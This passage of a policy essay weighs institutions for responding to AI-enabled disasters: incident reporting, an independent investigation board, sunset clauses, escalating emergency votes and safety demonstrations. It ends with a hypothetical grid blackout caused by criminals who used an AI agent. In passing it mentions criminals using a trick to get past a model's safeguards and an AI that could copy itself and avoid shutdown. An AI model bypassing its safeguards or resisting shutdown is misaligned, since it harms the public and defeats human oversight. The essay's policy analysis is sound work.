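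Mehta also argues that finding a danger is different from acting on it. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their agents two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Mehta proposes that a government coordinator pass each report to a standing group of specialists, independent of the company that sent it, who would have agreed in advance how to respond to such cases, for example by isolating a network or withdrawing access. Nobody has tried this scheme, and a simpler one has been slow to take effect. In March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress passed a law that would require infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks. The agency responsible missed its October 2025 deadline for writing the detailed rules.

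Serious incidents also need an investigator with no stake in the findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or make rules, so it has none of its own to defend. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear its conclusions. After an AI disaster, a similar board would guard against blaming the wrong cause and against self-serving accounts from companies.

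The board's weakness is that others can ignore its recommendations. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. The board finished its investigation in about a year and made 50 recommendations. Since 2008 it had been recommending that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the position of other traffic (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’*, 2026). The Senate unanimously passed a bill to require the equipment. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, testified that such a law would have prevented the collision (Roll Call, *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, 2026), but the bill fell one vote short in the House. In late July Homendy was still urging Congress to end the standoff (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026).

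AI companies still largely investigate their own incidents, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes the board as much like the National Transportation Safety Board. It could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it could not regulate. It would also collect anonymous reports of near misses. Members of both parties proposed a similar board in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

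It matters whether Congress creates such a board by law. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security failures. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause guards against the main danger after an attack, which is a hasty law that lasts too long. The best-known test is the Patriot Act, which had sixteen surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006, then repeatedly extended the other two along with a third power it had added in 2004. Some of the votes came too late to allow much review. In May 2011, President Obama was in France and had a machine sign one extension for him minutes before the deadline.

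In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used one of these powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress let the powers lapse for a day and then renewed them without the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate couldn't agree on another extension, and all three powers lapsed.

The sunset clause did eventually work, but it took more than eighteen years and a leak. A deadline forces legislators to vote, but they have little reason to change their minds if the government keeps its use of the power secret. A sunset clause should therefore also require the government to publish, before each vote, how often officials used the power and what they found.

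A sunset clause can also end a useful law. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that inspected chemical plants' defences against terrorists, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. Romano's proposal to put a sunset clause in every financial law would create many more chances to end a law this way. If AI safety rules had sunset clauses too, a company that disliked a rule would only have to delay the vote to renew it. Expiry dates are better suited to powers over citizens than to duties on companies. A law that requires companies to report incidents, for example, could call for a review after three years but keep the duty in force if the legislature does nothing.

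### Emergency powers that get harder to renew

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter kind of expiry in 2004. He thought a terrorist attack was unlikely to destroy the government of a stable democracy, and that the greater danger was a frightened government permanently weakening civil liberties. In his "emergency constitution", the president could act alone for a week, or two if Congress was not in session. A simple majority of Congress could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it by two months would take 60% of the vote, another two months 70%, and every later extension 80%.

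The rising threshold lets a steadily smaller minority end the emergency. It should also make the president more careful, because he will soon need his opponents' votes. Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to all the documents, so that they would know what they were voting on.

France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks gives a rough idea of how Ackerman's scheme might work. Deputies approved the first extension almost unanimously. In May 2016, with few deputies present, they approved another by only 46 to 20, just under 70%. Under the scheme, the emergency would have ended that month unless the government had found more votes. After the Nice attack in July, deputies voted 489 to 26 for a further extension, enough to meet any of Ackerman's thresholds. The scheme might therefore have interrupted the emergency for several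 weeks, but it wouldn't have stopped a government with such broad support from renewing it. Ackerman accepts that no legal structure could protect civil liberties if attacks became constant.

American law does nearly the opposite. Weitzman (2021) explains in *Back to Good* that since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, the president can veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency he has declared, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

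Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his own solution. If politicians panic after an attack and exploit other people's fear, it is hard to see why they would adopt a scheme to restrain themselves, or respect it once they had. The objection is weaker in a quiet year than just after an attack, because neither party knows which of them will hold power in the next emergency, so both might accept limits. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complain that Ackerman left the emergency powers vague. Ackerman himself recognises that officials may declare more emergencies once a procedure for them exists.

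For AI, the thresholds would suit an order to shut down a model or a power to search users' conversations. They would suit controls on a dangerous open-weight model less well, because the danger might last for years and a fifth of the legislature could end the controls while people still needed them.

### Whether a demonstration can replace a disaster

Safe demonstrations could make deadly warnings unnecessary if people learned as much from them as from disasters. In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory staged a cyberattack on a large diesel generator. They repeatedly disconnected and reconnected it out of step with the grid until it shook, smoked and broke down, and CNN later broadcast the video. The organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids sent electricity companies advice about the weakness that year, and was still sending them recommendations about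 it in 2010.

Audiences can always object that the people running a demonstration chose its conditions. Gwern, in a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, says that early AI failures will look amateurish, even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. People may also find a near miss reassuring. For example, some people who hear about the times nuclear war almost started will answer that it never did.

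Forecasts also suggest that sceptics would react only modestly to a convincing demonstration. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that sceptics would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even this tenfold increase might not be enough to make them support drastic measures.

The best evidence that demonstrations can work is the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, which apparently changed some officials' minds before anyone disclosed a breach. Software companies could check whether the flaws the model found were real. Other demonstrations could also let outsiders check the results. For example, an electricity company could choose the equipment, and a known sceptic could write the test and say beforehand which result would change his mind. He might still find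 an excuse not to change it, but he would have to explain it in public.

Researchers also have to be selective, because if they present every odd laboratory result as proof of danger, people will stop listening before a serious one appears. After a demonstration, there are no bereaved families to testify in Congress, so it is more likely to persuade officials than to force them to act.

### Three days without power

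Suppose that one February, criminals use an AI agent to break into the company that supplies electricity to a city of four million. They cut the power for three days, killing ninety people and causing $2 billion in damage. The agent runs on a commercial model, and the criminals used a trick to get past its safeguards. The model's developer had noticed someone trying the same trick five weeks earlier. A death toll of ninety is plausible. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that about 90 more people than usual died in New York during the blackout of August 2003, which was shorter but affected twice as many people.

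Without preparation, nobody knows what happened in the first week. The electricity company suspects faulty equipment, and the prime minister blames a foreign state. After the 2003 blackout, Canadian officials first blamed lightning in New York and then a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but it had begun in Ohio with overgrown trees and broken alarm software. The AI developer finds the criminals' conversations on the fourth day, and its lawyers advise it to say nothing. The government declares an emergency and orders every AI company to hand over its users' conversations.

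With the tools in place, the developer had to report the earlier attempt, so a coordinator already has a description of the trick. Other developers block it on the second day. Investigators copy the records before anyone can delete them. They announce that an AI agent was involved but that they don't know who was using it. Some ministers blame the foreign state anyway. The government can still demand conversations, but only for a week before parliament votes.

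In the third month without preparation, parliament is considering a ban on open-weight models, which the criminals never used, and a licensing law that lawyers for the two largest AI companies drafted. The developer has published its own account, in which it blames the electricity company's passwords. The emergency continues because no law sets when it must end.

In the prepared country, the investigators also blame the passwords, but they add that the agent did in two days what would have taken skilled hackers months. Parliament passes a bill that a committee had finished the year before. The bill requires electricity companies to separate their control systems from the internet and gives them money to do it. Meanwhile, an if-then rule has required the developer to switch off the model's hacking abilities until outside testers approve a fix. The shutdown hurts hospitals, which were using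 the same abilities to find holes in their own software, and some of those holes stay open for six weeks. The government asks to extend the emergency but gets 57% of the vote, short of the 60% it needs, so the emergency ends.

Without preparation, by the second year the power to read conversations has become part of ordinary law, and the police use it mostly for drug cases. The control systems are still connected to the internet. Parliament may yet deal with them, since legislatures sometimes act this long after a disaster. The US Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory in August 2005, two years after the 2003 blackout, a change people had been proposing since the 1990s.

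The prepared country has problems too. Electricity companies have met only half of the investigators' recommendations and are lobbying for more time. But the investigators publish a list of the ones that are late, and the duty to separate the control systems stays in force while parliament debates it. Parliament had also passed a narrower power to search conversations, which expires after eighteen months unless renewed. Published figures show that officials used it 400 times and found nothing about attacks on the grid in 391 of those cases, so parliament lets it lapse.

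If the criminals had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had conversations to report, and no developer could have blocked the trick or switched anything off. The investigators could still have found the weak passwords, and the emergency would still have needed 60% of the vote.
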